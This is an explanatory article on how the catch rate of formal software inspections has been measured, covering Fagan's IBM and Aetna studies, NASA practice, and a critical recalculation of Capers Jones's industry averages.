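# Measured defect removal efficiency of formal software inspections

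## What a formal inspection is and how its catch rate is measured

A formal software inspection is a planned reading of a design or program by a small trained team whose only task is to find defects. A defect is a fault in a document or program that causes a malfunction or departs from the specification. Michael Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described the method as IBM practised it. Companies and researchers have tried ever since to measure the catch rate, which is the share of the defects that such a team finds. Their results range from under 20 percent to over 90 percent. These old measurements are of interest again because people now have to read long programs and documents written by AI systems.

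### How an inspection runs

Fagan put inspections at fixed points in a project. One comes when the detailed design is complete, with each design statement expected to become three to ten instructions of code. Another comes when the code first compiles (translates into a form the computer can run) without errors, before anyone tests it. Teams can inspect test plans, test cases and manuals in much the same way.

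Fagan considered four people a good team size. The designer produced the design, the coder turns it into a program, the tester writes or runs the tests, and the moderator leads the team. The moderator must be a competent programmer with some brief special training, and preferably comes from an unrelated project. Later versions of the method use the word "author" for whoever made the material under inspection. They also have a reader, who talks the others through it, and a recorder, who writes down the defects. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) requires at least three people and bars the author from acting as reader, because authors tend to present what they meant to write instead of what is on the page.

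An inspection begins with an overview that briefs the whole team. Each member then studies the material alone until they understand it, using a checklist of clues and a ranking of the defect types found in recent inspections. At the meeting, the reader paraphrases the material piece by piece, covering all the logic and every branch at least once. The others interrupt when something looks wrong, and pursue a question only until they recognise a defect. The moderator notes its type and severity, and the reading continues. The team doesn't look for solutions at the meeting, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. Afterwards, the author repairs the defects, a step called rework. In the follow-up, the moderator checks the repairs, and if more than five percent of the material has changed, the team reinspects all of it.

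Formal inspection is slow. For systems programming, Fagan's planning figures for a design are 100 lines an hour in preparation and 130 in the meeting. Sessions last at most two hours because teams find fewer defects after that. Including the overview and rework, inspecting a thousand lines takes a team of four about 100 person-hours.

Fagan expected preparation to turn up few defects and the meeting to find most of them. NASA has since shifted some of the defect finding to preparation. Its inspectors must submit possible defects at least one working day before the meeting, and the moderator can postpone the meeting if the team has not prepared.

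### Lighter reviews, and where inspection survives

Fagan contrasted his method with the walk-through, in which the author of the material leads colleagues through it. A walk-through mixes the search for errors with discussion of design alternatives, and it has no trained moderator and no check on the repairs. Walk-throughs also varied so much that Fagan thought their results were unrepeatable, which makes a catch rate for them hard to interpret.

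Most teams today use an even lighter process. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request. One or more colleagues read it, comment on particular lines, and accept or reject it after the programmer has revised it (*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 2026). There is no meeting, and reviewers work on their own schedules. According to *Following Dragons* (2026), this kind of review has largely replaced inspection. It has since become somewhat more formal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) notes that many teams now have checklists and rules on how many approvals a change needs.

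Studies disagree about how well ordinary code review finds defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, cites research in which review comments are mainly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) cites other studies in which review does help to find defects, though it presents a system that picks out changes for which automated checks can replace the human reviewer. Either way, a catch rate from formal inspections probably overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch in an ordinary pull request.

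Under rules in force until March 2027, NASA (2022) requires project managers to hold peer reviews or inspections of requirements, plans, code and test procedures, with a checklist, set criteria for starting and finishing, and recorded measurements. Managers may choose a lighter peer review over a full formal inspection. In NASA's current handbook, *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists* describes much the same roles and steps as Fagan's and gives a rule of thumb that a well-run inspection can be expected to remove 60 to 90 percent of the defects in any kind of material. Readers can judge such a percentage only if they know how the total number of defects was determined.

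### Defects found, divided by defects present

The formula itself is short:

removal efficiency = defects found ÷ defects present

Strictly, removal efficiency counts only the defects that the author repairs after the inspection, so it equals the catch rate only if the author correctly repairs every defect found. NASA requires authors to fix all major defects but lets them decide whether to fix minor ones. A repair can also introduce a new defect, known as a bad fix. Fagan's formula, however, counts the defects that the inspection found.

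If the removal efficiency is known, the formula also gives the residual defects, those still present after the review. Fagan's example is an inspection that finds 10 errors at an efficiency of 50 percent, which leaves an estimated 10 in the module. In general, with efficiency E written as a fraction,

defects left = defects found × (1 − E) ÷ E

so the same 10 finds would leave 2 or 3 defects at 80 percent and 40 at 20 percent. The estimate is only as good as E, and it assumes that E stays roughly constant from one inspection to the next.

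The moderator has the numerator, the number of defects the inspection found, within a day of the meeting, but nobody knows the true denominator, the number of defects there were to find. *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of RIT course slides, notes that only defects somebody has found are known, and that the total keeps growing as people find more. A rate computed later is therefore more accurate but less useful to the project that produced it.

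Companies mostly estimate the total number of defects by adding those found in later tests and in use to those found by the inspection. Suppose an inspection finds 60 defects and people later find 40 more. The removal efficiency is 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. But if another 20 defects remain undiscovered, the true figure is 60 out of 120, or 50 percent. The method therefore tends to overstate efficiency, especially where testing was weak or the period of use was short. Fagan's best-known result, 82 percent for a program at the insurer Aetna, counts only defects found by the end of six months of use. Bugs that programmers fix without reporting them also raise the figure.

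The same method can also understate the catch rate if it counts defects introduced after the inspection as missed. In an invented project in RIT's slides, a design review finds 16 defects and all later stages together find 145, which gives the review a catch rate of 16 out of 161, or 10 percent. However, 113 of the 145 entered the product after the review, most of them during coding. Without those, the review found 16 of 48, or 33 percent. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes this correction, which traces each later defect to the stage where it arose and counts only those that the inspection should have caught. The correction matters less for code inspections, since fewer new defects come in after them. For the coding stage of RIT's project, it raises the rate from 42 to 47 percent.

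A researcher can avoid the problem of not knowing the total number of defects by running a known-defect experiment, in which reviewers inspect material whose defects the researcher planted or listed beforehand. The researcher can then count every miss, but the result may not carry over to a working project. The experiment is more likely to understate a project team's catch rate than to overstate it, because people in an experiment often know the program less well than a project team does and have less at stake in it. It can still overstate the rate, because planted defects may be easier to spot than accidental ones, and a list that omits some real defects makes the reviewers look better than they were.

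Capture-recapture comes from biology, where it is used to estimate the size of wild animal populations. In an inspection, several reviewers read the same document independently, and the overlap between their finds is used to estimate the total number of defects. If they keep finding the same ones, there are probably few others. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested a range of these estimators on data from real inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, which makes the catch rate too high, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. Part of the problem is that some defects are harder to find than others. Everyone finds the easy ones, so the overlap can suggest that few defects remain even when there are hard ones that nobody found.

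### Efficiency, effectiveness and units of size

Authors disagree on what to call the share of defects that an inspection finds. Fagan called it "error detection efficiency". RIT's slides call it "defect removal effectiveness" and list "defect removal efficiency" and "fault containment" among its other names. Briand and colleagues (1997) call it "effectiveness". They reserve "efficiency" for measures that take cost into account, so they exclude Fagan's measure from their comparison of efficiency models. Other authors use "efficiency" for defects found per hour of work.

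The cost-based measures can also differ widely from each other. In one example that Briand and colleagues discuss, testing alone would cost 1,000 units, and an inspection costing 60 units saves 600 of them. Dividing the net saving of 540 by the cost of the inspection gives an efficiency of 9, while dividing it by the 1,000 units gives 0.54. Neither number is a catch rate, although a reader could easily mistake 0.54 for one in a table.

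The count also depends on whether it includes minor defects. A major defect is roughly one that would make the system fail in operation or miss a requirement, and a minor defect is anything less serious, excluding spelling and grammar mistakes. Definitions vary between organisations; NASA, for instance, also classes a defect as major if it would seriously affect budget or schedule. RIT's slides advise leaving minor defects out of most calculations because a team can improve its numbers by nitpicking.

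People usually count lines of code to compare pieces of work of different sizes. Fagan counted instructions and declarations but not comments. The alternative is function points, a partly subjective score for how much a program does, based on its inputs, outputs, files and interfaces.

### Counts that give no catch rate

Many inspection programmes never attempt the denominator. They report defects per page or per hour, and the records of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs uncrewed planetary missions for NASA, are a well-documented case. Kelly, Sherif and Hops, in *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, went through 203 inspections on five projects between February 1987 and April 1990. Only 34 were inspections of code; the rest dealt with requirements, designs and test documents. Here are the averages per inspection:

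| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Participants | 5.2 |
| Pages covered | 35.4 |
| Staff hours | 27.7 |
| Major defects found | 4.2 |
| Minor defects found | 13.0 |

Finding a defect took 1.1 staff hours, and fixing it and checking the repair took another half hour. Other JPL projects had recently spent 5 to 17 hours fixing each defect during formal testing, so these counts were enough to make the business case for inspections. But they do not show how many defects the teams missed, since 17 defects found in 35 pages could be 17 out of 20 or 17 out of 80.

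The trends in the data have the same problem. The curve that Kelly and colleagues fitted falls from about 1.7 defects found per page in requirements documents to about 0.3 in code. Requirements documents may contain more defects per page, or teams may catch a larger share of them, and the counts are compatible with both explanations. Code inspections also found about three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reader, but the two groups read different code. The audited code was all new, while much of the inspected code was reused.

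Teams that inspected more pages in one inspection found fewer defects per page. The longer documents were hardly cleaner, so the teams were probably hurrying. NASA draws that conclusion and recommends inspecting at most 10 pages an hour for code and 15 for software requirements. This is indirect evidence that fast teams miss more defects than slow ones, but it doesn't measure how many defects the slow teams miss.

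NASA's standard still has moderators record the size of the material, the hours spent, and the major and minor defects found and corrected, but the list doesn't include defects the inspection missed. A project could therefore follow the standard fully and still not know its catch rate until someone traced later test failures back to the inspected material.

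## Fagan's measurements at IBM and Aetna

In June 1975 two programmers at the insurer Aetna, in Hartford, Connecticut, wrote a program of eight modules and 4,439 statements in COBOL, a language for business software. Their department changed only one thing about its usual way of working: teams of three to five people inspected the detailed design and later the code. Fagan published the results the following year:

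| Stage | Errors found | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Design and code inspections | 38 | 82% |
| Unit test and preparation for acceptance test | 8 | 18% |
| Acceptance test | 0 | 0% |
| First six months of use | 0 | 0% |

In a unit test, programmers test each module on its own. In an acceptance test, the customer checks the program before accepting it. About half of the 38 errors were logic errors, and in most of those the designer had left something out.

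The 82 percent is the combined result of the design and code inspections. If both inspections caught the same share of the errors present, that share was probably between 58 and 82 percent. It would be 58 percent if all the errors were already in the design, because both inspections could catch them, and 82 percent if they all arose in coding, because only the code inspection could. Fagan's table doesn't separate the results of the two inspections.

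Fagan cites an IBM marketing newsletter as his source for the project. IBM had a reason to publicize a customer's success, and nobody knows how many trials with worse results went unreported.

### A count or a rate?

The error column in Fagan's table is headed "per K.NCSS", which means per thousand statements. If the heading is correct, the inspectors found about 169 errors in the program and the testers about 36. Briand and colleagues instead read the same numbers as plain counts, which total 46 errors.

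The literal reading is more likely. As a plain count, 38 errors would be fewer than 9 per thousand statements, which is low for IBM's inspections at the time. Fagan's sample list of error-prone modules runs from 15 to 31 per thousand lines. IBM's 1978 manual for companies considering the method, *Inspections in Application Development*, describes an English project where inspectors found about 22 major errors per thousand lines, or 72 including minor ones. The rounding also weakly supports the literal reading. Whole counts of 38 and 8 give 82.6 and 17.4 percent, which round to 83 and 17, but Fagan printed 82 and 18. He might have calculated those percentages from exact counts and rounded the rates afterwards.

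The catch rate is nearly the same on both readings, but they differ in how many undiscovered errors it would take to change it. With *h* more errors hidden in the program, in the same units as the table, the rate is

38 ÷ (46 + *h*)

The rate falls to 68 percent if *h* is 10 and to 50 percent if *h* is 30. A fall to 68 percent would take about 44 hidden errors in the whole program on the literal reading, 10 per thousand, but only 10 on Briand and colleagues' reading.

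If 10 errors per thousand statements remained undetected, testing and six months of use exposed only 8 of the 18 per thousand that the inspectors missed. That is possible, since a business program can contain faults in branches that run once a year, and Fagan doesn't say how heavily Aetna used this one. The zeros in the table are also a little uncertain, because one or two errors in 4,439 statements is less than half an error per thousand, which rounds to zero.

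### The operating-system study

Fagan's other study, at IBM, was mainly about productivity. Three programmers designed part of a large operating-system component and 13 wrote the code. Teams inspected the design, the code and the unit testing. In the last inspection, they checked whether the programmers had carried out their test plan in full. Productivity in the coding stage rose by 23 percent, counting the time spent on inspections and repairs. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51. The inspection of unit testing took 20 hours more than it saved, so IBM dropped it.

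People often work harder when they know someone is studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. To check for it, Fagan waited until inspections had become routine and then picked a control sample at random from many pieces of work. The productivity gain in that sample was 22 percent, compared with 23 percent originally, so the novelty of being studied explains little of the original gain. This is good evidence on productivity, but it doesn't test the catch rate, and Fagan describes no such control for Aetna.

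In the same study, testers found 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines in the inspected component than in a similar one that had gone through walk-throughs, between the end of unit test and system test (the test of all the parts together). The inspections' catch rate can be calculated from this figure only if the rate for walk-throughs is known. If both components started with equally many errors and testers found the same share of what was left, the inspectors missed 62 percent as many errors as the walk-through groups did. The inspections would then have caught 69 percent of the errors if the walk-throughs caught half, and 50 percent if the walk-throughs caught a fifth.

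Fagan gives only one catch rate for systems programming. In that case, the design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. He adds that each inspection alone found a smaller share. The total excludes errors that customers found later, so even two thirds is probably too high.

Fagan had also invented the method he measured. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalled first trying inspections on a project he managed, part of an operating system, while colleagues ridiculed him. Over three and a half years, he and his team varied the number of inspectors and their roles, measured the results, interviewed those involved, and repeated this until they saw no further improvement. The 1976 figures therefore describe a process that its inventor had tuned, in a company where he could insist on it, and a team that learns the method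 from a manual may well do worse.

### How fast the teams read

Fagan's planning figures for operating-system code are somewhat faster than those for its design. He also allowed for repairs, at 20 hours per thousand lines after a design inspection and 16 after a code inspection. He called all these figures conservative. The Aetna teams went much faster, and IBM's English project was mostly in between. The table gives lines or statements per hour:

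| Step | Systems programming (planned) | Aetna | English project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, preparation | 100 | 898 | 275 |
| Design, meeting | 130 | 652 | 275 |
| Code, preparation | 125 | 709 | 125 |
| Code, meeting | 150 | 539 | 225 |

At these speeds, the Aetna teams needed about 11 hours of preparation and about 15 hours of meetings to go through the whole program twice. Fagan described their rates as four to six times those for systems programming and thought that inspections of business software would cost much less if the rates held generally. They did not hold for the team in England, which prepared for code inspections no faster than Fagan had planned for operating systems, possibly because some of its modules were large.

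The Aetna speeds make it hard to credit the 82 percent to slow, careful reading. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) counted a review as rushed if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. Aetna's code meetings ran at 2.7 times that limit. COBOL is a wordy language, so each statement may have taken less time to check. Or the team may have missed many defects that six months of use didn't reveal. The limit has little support in Krutauz and colleagues' data from the web browser Chrome and the software toolkit Qt. They found no direct link between their measures of modern code review, including rushing, and post-release defects.

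### 93 percent in England

Briand and colleagues report further results that Fagan published in 1986. At IBM in Britain, inspectors found 93 percent of all the defects detected over the life of a 6,271-line program written in PL/I. At Standard Bank of South Africa and at American Express, inspectors found over 50 percent without trained moderators.

The projects differed in more than whether they had a trained moderator, so the gap may not measure the moderator's value. Standard Bank's software ran to 143,000 lines, more than 20 times the length of the British program, and American Express inspected 13,000 lines of system code. "Over 50 percent" is also only a lower limit.

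The 93 percent needs a correction that is larger than the gap between most published catch rates. The English project in IBM's manual also produced 6,271 lines of PL/I, so it is almost certainly the same one, although the manual puts the team at five people and Briand and colleagues mention seven programmers. The program kept track of spare parts that IBM's service engineers took out or returned. The manual gives the errors stage by stage, with only major ones counted for the inspections:

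| Stage | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Initial design inspections | 2 |
| Detailed design inspections | 40 |
| Code inspections | 94 |
| Unit test | 41 |
| System test | 11 |
| Pilot installation and first six months of use | 0 |

The inspectors found 136 major errors, and system test found 11. Inspection therefore caught 136 of 147, or 93 percent, so Fagan's figure seems to leave out the 41 errors from unit test. With those included, the rate is 136 of 188, or **72 percent**. Fagan may have had later counts by 1986, but any errors that users had reported by then would only have lowered the rate. Aetna's 82 percent includes unit test, so the comparable figure here is 72 percent.

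Unlike the Aetna table, these counts also allow an estimate for code inspections alone. The inspectors found 94 errors in the code and left at least 52 for the testers. That is a catch rate of 64 percent, assuming that all 52 were already in the code when the inspectors read it and that no others stayed hidden.

The inspectors also noted 313 minor errors. Including them would raise the overall rate from 72 to 90 percent, because testing doesn't reveal errors such as missing comments. Fagan doesn't say whether the 38 errors at Aetna include minor ones. If they do, the Aetna teams caught less than 82 percent of the serious errors.

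Even so, the English project did better in system test than a similar IBM project that used walk-throughs and that IBM regarded highly. Its program had 1.8 errors per thousand statements, against 5.1 in the other project. The inspections probably removed many errors that walk-throughs would have left.

### From one program to a general rule

In 1976 Fagan presented the two thirds and the 82 percent as observations of one development each, and warned that the operating-system results "cannot be considered representative of every situation". By 2002 he ran his own company, Michael Fagan Associates, and was less guarded. He wrote that IBM had asked him to promote inspections in its other divisions once the process was proven "beyond a shadow of a doubt" to reduce the defects customers report. He attributed weaker results elsewhere to poor execution. That may often be right, but it makes his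 claims for inspections hard to test, since any low catch rate can be blamed on a badly run inspection.

Other writers left out the circumstances of Fagan's measurements. O'Reilly's *Formal Inspections*, an extract from the programming handbook *Code Complete*, calls inspections "extremely effective in detecting defects" and directs readers to the 1976 paper for more. Briand and colleagues included the 82 and 93 percent in an industry-wide benchmark, along with other companies' figures. NASA's rule of thumb, 60 to 90 percent, is for a single well-run inspection, whereas Fagan's two high figures each combine at least two rounds. *A Review of Software Inspections*, a University of Maryland report on two decades of the method, found "universal agreement" that inspections work, but also a "disturbing pattern" in how researchers had evaluated them.

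IfSQ's *Code Inspection Boosts Productivity* lists a productivity improvement of 20 percent or more as a research finding, without naming a project. Fagan's 23 percent was for the coding stage of one component. Aetna's 25 percent saving was only relative to an estimating program's forecast of 62 programmer-days; the work took 46.5. For the English project, IBM estimated a net saving of 9 percent, based on assumed repair times and the assumption that users of the program would go on to report six errors.

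## Capers Jones's figures and where they come from

Capers Jones was a researcher and manager at IBM in the 1970s and later became a consultant on software measurement. Fagan published results for a handful of projects, whereas Jones gives averages for the whole US software industry and for almost every kind of review and test. Writers who need a typical catch rate therefore often take it from him. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, presented a long list of removal efficiencies as measured ranges, including these:

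| Activity | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal design inspection | 65% | 87% | 97% |
| Formal code inspection | 60% | 85% | 96% |
| Formal requirements inspection | 50% | 78% | 90% |
| Static analysis (a tool scans the code without running it) | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| Informal peer review | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Desk-checking (programmers reread their own work) | 25% | 45% | 55% |
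| System test | 27% | 42% | 55% |
| Unit test, manual | 15% | 38% | 50% |
| Regression test (rerunning old tests after a change) | 35% | 35% | 45% |

By Jones's averages, a formal code inspection misses 15 percent of the defects and an informal peer review misses 50 percent. Of the 17 kinds of test he lists, 14 remove fewer than half of the defects on average. He concludes that only a combination of inspections, static analysis and testing can remove more than 95 percent of a program's defects before release.

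Some entries look more like estimates than measurements. Regression testing has a minimum and an average of 35 percent, which is possible only if every project scored 35, yet its maximum is 45. Every minimum for the activities before testing is a multiple of five, although Jones prints two decimal places. He writes that design and code inspections are more than 65 percent efficient, but his minimum for code inspections is 60. Jones probably rounded heavily or filled some gaps by judgement, though these inconsistencies don't show that the averages are wrong.

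### The 90-day cut-off

Jones also uses defects found later to estimate the total, but he stops counting after the first 90 days of use. His cumulative removal efficiency is the share of all defects that reviews and tests together removed before release. If the developers found 90 defects and customers report 10, it is 90 percent.

The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group, which collects project data from many companies, stops counting defects after 30 days. Jones (2012), in *Software Quality Metrics*, estimates that customers report only about a fifth as many defects in 30 days as in 90. In the example, they would report 2 defects instead of 10, and the calculated efficiency for the same program would rise from 90 percent to 98 percent (90 out of 92).

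A 90-day limit has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)*, Michael Bolton, a software testing consultant, describes a client for whom even six months was too short. The client sold to large corporations, which took about a year to try out a new version and up to two years to install it everywhere. Most bug reports came in after the managers had stopped counting and moved on to other projects.

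The cut-off matters less for the catch rate of a single inspection, because testers find many of the defects the inspectors missed. Suppose an inspection finds 60 defects, testers find 30 and customers report 10 within 90 days. The inspection's catch rate is 60 percent with the 90-day cut-off and 65 percent with the 30-day cut-off.

Which defects are counted can make a much bigger difference. Jones puts the US average at 5.00 defects per function point: 1.75 in code, 1.25 in design, 1.00 in requirements, 0.60 in user documents and 0.40 from bad fixes. Companies remove 95 percent of the coding defects before release but only 77 percent of the requirements defects, and 85 percent overall. His 2012 article also includes output from Software Risk Master, a prediction tool he and his company built. In that output, a design inspection finds 87 percent of the design defects but only 22 percent of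 all defects, because the total includes later coding defects, as in RIT's invented project.

### Jones's two examples, recalculated

To show the effect of inspections, Jones compares two hypothetical programs of 1,000 function points each. The first has 5,000 defects and goes through four tests: unit, function, regression and system. The second has 4,500 defects and goes through design and code inspections before the same four tests. Jones gives a cumulative removal efficiency of 85.32 percent for the first program and 98.33 percent for the second. These figures are not measurements, because he assumed the number of defects and the efficiency of every step.

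The calculation also contains mistakes. Jones assumes that 7 percent of repairs introduce a new defect in the tested program and 3.5 percent in the inspected one. Unit testing finds 38 percent of the tested program's 5,000 defects, or 1,900, which leaves 3,100. Bad fixes then add 133, so 3,233 defects should remain. Jones subtracts the 133 instead and gets 2,967. He also subtracts bad fixes after the regression and system tests, and ignores them after the function test. The tested program therefore reaches customers with 613 defects, fewer than the 701 it would have if no repair introduced a defect. For the inspected program, he correctly adds the bad fixes after the inspections but makes the same mistakes during testing.

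Jones's final percentages don't follow his own definition either. The tested program had 4,178 defects removed and 613 delivered, so by that definition its efficiency is 4,178 / (4,178 + 613), or 87.2 percent. Jones seems to have calculated 1 − 613 / 4,178 instead, which gives a lower percentage and so partly cancels the effect of subtracting the bad fixes.

The correct calculation for each step, with efficiency *E* and a share *b* of repairs that introduce a new defect, is

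defects left = defects before × (1 − *E* + *bE*)

Applied throughout, it gives these results:

| | Tested only | Inspected and tested |
|---|---|---|
| Defects at the start | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Defects delivered, according to Jones | 613 | 76 |
| Defects delivered, with bad fixes added | 835 | 91 |
| Removal efficiency, according to Jones | 85.32% | 98.33% |
| Removal efficiency, Jones's totals and definition | 87.2% | 98.4% |
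| Removal efficiency, with bad fixes added | 84.3% | 98.0% |

The corrected percentages are within about one point of Jones's, and the contrast between the two programs remains. The number of defects that reach customers changes much more, rising by 36 percent for the tested program and 20 percent for the inspected one. When efficiency is close to 100 percent, few defects remain, so a small error in the efficiency changes their number by a large proportion.

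The share of bad fixes also varies around Jones's average of 7 percent. *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods* puts it at a fraction of 1 percent for an excellent programmer working on simple code, and at over 25 percent for a novice repairing a complicated, error-prone module. Jones recalls a lawsuit over a financial package in which the vendor's first four attempts to fix one bug all failed, and each added new bugs. If a quarter of all repairs were bad fixes, the tested program would ship with about 1,260 defects.

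Inspections account for most of the difference between the two programs. Jones also assumes that the inspected program starts with fewer defects, has half the rate of bad fixes and goes through more efficient tests. He attributes part of this to the Team Software Process, a development method its programmers use. Adding only an inspection with 85 percent efficiency to the tested program would cut its delivered defects from 835 to 175. Jones's other assumptions account for the further drop to 91.

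Jones assumes that inspections raise the efficiency of each major test by more than five percent. Briand and colleagues point out that inspections can instead lower test efficiency, since the defects that survive a good inspection may be harder to find than the average defect.

The 85 percent for the inspections is probably too high as well, because the 4,500 defects include mistakes in requirements and user documents. In Jones's US averages, design and coding defects make up 3.00 of the 5.00 defects per function point. Inspectors who caught 87 percent of the design defects and 85 percent of the coding defects would remove only about half of the total, though they would also notice some mistakes of other kinds. If the inspections removed 60 percent of all defects, the inspected program would ship with 214 defects instead of 91, and its cumulative efficiency would still be 95 percent.

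In 2012 Jones published another pair of examples, with 1,000 defects each, seven tests and no bad fixes. Removal efficiency was 86.6 percent without inspections and 99.5 percent with inspections and static analysis. Several of the rates he assumed are below the minimums he had presented as measured a year earlier. Performance tests, for instance, find 12 percent of the defects in one example and 17 percent in the other, against an earlier minimum of 30 percent. Static analysis finds 60 percent, against a minimum of 65.

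Without inspections, the 2011 and 2012 examples both come close to the 85 percent that Jones gives as the US average, one with four tests and the other with seven weaker ones. Many different sets of rates can produce the same total, so the match with the average is no evidence that the rate for any one test or inspection is right.

### Lower averages before 2011

Jones's earlier averages for inspections were much lower. Steve McConnell's *Code Complete* has a table adapted from several sources, including a 1986 book and a 1996 article by Jones. Its middle column is the modal rate, meaning the most common one, so it isn't strictly comparable with an average:

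| Activity | Lowest | Modal | Highest | Jones's 2011 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal design inspection | 45% | 55% | 65% | 87% |
| Formal code inspection | 45% | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| Informal code review | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% (all informal peer reviews) |
| Desk-checking of code | 20% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| Unit test | 15% | 30% | 50% | 38% (manual) |
| System test | 25% | 40% | 55% | 42% |

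The difference between a mode and an average can't explain a gap this large. The highest rate for design inspections in the older table, 65 percent, is the lowest in the 2011 list. For code inspections, the 2011 average is 15 percentage points above the older maximum. The rates for system testing and desk-checking hardly changed.

The benchmark by Briand and colleagues also points to a lower average in the 1990s. Their most likely catch rate for design inspections, 57 percent, is the midpoint between 54 percent, from one large project, and the industry mean in Jones (1996), an article also called *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*. That mean must have been about 60 percent. Because the benchmark includes Jones's figure, it is not an independent check on him.

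Even the 60 percent may describe something broader than one inspection. *Impact of combining code/design reviews*, a spreadsheet, copies a table by Jones on four formal methods, which are design inspection, code inspection, quality assurance and testing. Projects that used none of them removed a median of 40 percent of their defects. The medians ranged from 45 to 60 percent with one method and from 65 to 85 percent with two, and the median was 99 percent with all four. Burke's *the best ways to find bugs in your code* reports the same 99 percent for all four methods and the same upper limit of 68 percent for a single method.

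The percentages in that table evidently cover everything a project did to remove defects. If the 60 percent figure also does, inspection caught at most 60 percent of the defects, and only a third if the project's other work removed 40 percent of those the inspectors missed. The 2011 average of 85 to 87 percent would then be an even bigger increase.

IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects* cites the 1996 article for the finding that design and code inspections together usually remove at least 70 percent of a product's defects. At the 2011 averages, a design inspection followed by a code inspection would leave about 2 percent of the defects already in the design.

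Jones's general statements became more confident too. In *Estimating Software Costs, 2nd Edition* (2007), he wrote that inspections find about twice as many bugs as any form of testing, and that most testing finds less than 30 percent. This implies that a typical inspection catches roughly 60 percent. By the end of 2012 he described inspections as "consistently topping 85%", which contradicts his own 2011 list, where code inspections average 85 percent and some catch only 60 percent.

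Inspections may have improved over those years, or Jones may have gained clients who were better at them. The 2011 article doesn't mention the earlier figures or explain the change.

### The companies behind the averages

Jones and Bonsignour report in *The Economics of Software Quality* that Jones and his colleagues had collected records from more than 600 companies and 30 government organisations and reviewed more than 13,000 projects. But the 2011 article doesn't identify any of the projects behind its inspection rates, so outsiders can't recalculate the averages. It also doesn't give the number of projects that used formal inspections or explain how project staff decided what counted as a defect.

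In a passage that Bolton quotes from the 1997 edition of Jones's book *Applied Software Measurement*, Jones himself called such data "clearly biased" because very few companies track defects precisely enough throughout a product's life. The companies behind the book's figures used formal inspections and a full series of tests. In the 2008 edition, Jones wrote that only a few leading companies, such as IBM, Motorola and AT&T, had such data.

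Even so, Jones presented the results as US averages. Companies that keep careful defect records probably also run careful inspections, so their catch rates are likely to be above the industry's. But careful records also capture more of the defects found late, which lowers the calculated rate. The first effect is probably larger, because Jones ranks the companies he describes among the best for quality.

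Bolton's most damaging finding is that every number in a table headed "U.S. Averages for Software Quality" was the same when Jones showed it in talks in 2000, 2002, 2005, 2008, 2010, 2012 and 2013. Over that period, programmers adopted new methods and began writing for smartphones, and Jones reported that he was adding new projects every month. Averages from a growing collection of data should have changed at least a little. One of Bolton's readers suggested that Jones had made the slide once and never updated it. Bolton replied that most of the talks were titled as surveys of the state of the art in the year they were given.

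Jones's 2011 article gives a total of 5.00 defects per function point, dated "circa 2011". His article from the end of 2012 gives the same total and breakdown, dated "circa 2012".

Bolton also objects that Jones changed the meaning of "defect potential", his term for the total number of defects. In 1997 Jones defined it as the sum of all defects that developers and customers found, but in 2008 he defined it as the "probable number" found. The later definition sounds like a forecast rather than a count, and Bolton could find no explanation of how Jones arrived at it. Defect potential is the denominator of removal efficiency, so if it is a forecast, the percentage is too.

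In an earlier DevelopSense post, Bolton pointed out another problem, with the size of the collection. Jones's slides list about 12,000 projects in 2002 and about 13,500 in 2013, with 50 to 75 new projects added each month. Even 50 a month would have added 6,600 projects over those 11 years, but the reported total grew by only 1,500. Bolton miscounts the time between January 2008 and November 2010 as 21 months instead of 33, so the discrepancy for that period is larger than he calculated. Jones should have added at least 1,650 projects, but his total rose by 1,000.

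Readers of the post suggested innocent explanations, such as that clients had abandoned projects or that Jones regularly removed old data from his collection. Both are possible, but neither appears in Jones's slides, and he didn't respond in the comments.

Bolton's evidence applies most directly to the average number of defects and the cumulative 85 percent figure. The problem with Jones's inspection rates, which come from a different table, is that they rose by 25 points or more without an explanation.

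Laurent Bossavit, a critic of software-engineering folklore who helped Bolton with both posts, argues in *Software Engineering's Telephone Game* that well-known claims in the field often rest on papers that are obscure, out of print or behind a paywall, and that newer articles cite very old papers as if they were recent research. Jones's numbers have spread in a similar way. Gack (2009) used his figure of 5.00 defects per function point in a model for comparing inspection and testing strategies, and warned that the values might not be correct in any particular situation. Because Gack's figure comes from Jones, it is not independent evidence for the number.

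### The case for using Jones's data

Companies rarely publish their defect counts, but Jones had access to records that few other researchers could see, through decades of work at IBM, at the telecommunications company ITT and with consulting clients. Floyd (2014), in a mostly critical review of *The Economics of Software Quality*, grants that few organisations can do such research and even fewer are willing to publish it. He criticises the book for repetition, factual slips and false precision, such as a subjective risk score of 9.80. Stephen Kan, an IBM quality manager who wrote a textbook on software metrics, praised the book's "valuable industry data" in an endorsement printed in the book itself.

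Jones's broad ranking is more stable than his percentages. Formal inspections rank well above informal reviews, and above nearly every individual kind of test, in both the older table and the 2011 list. A counting error that affected all activities equally would not change that ranking.

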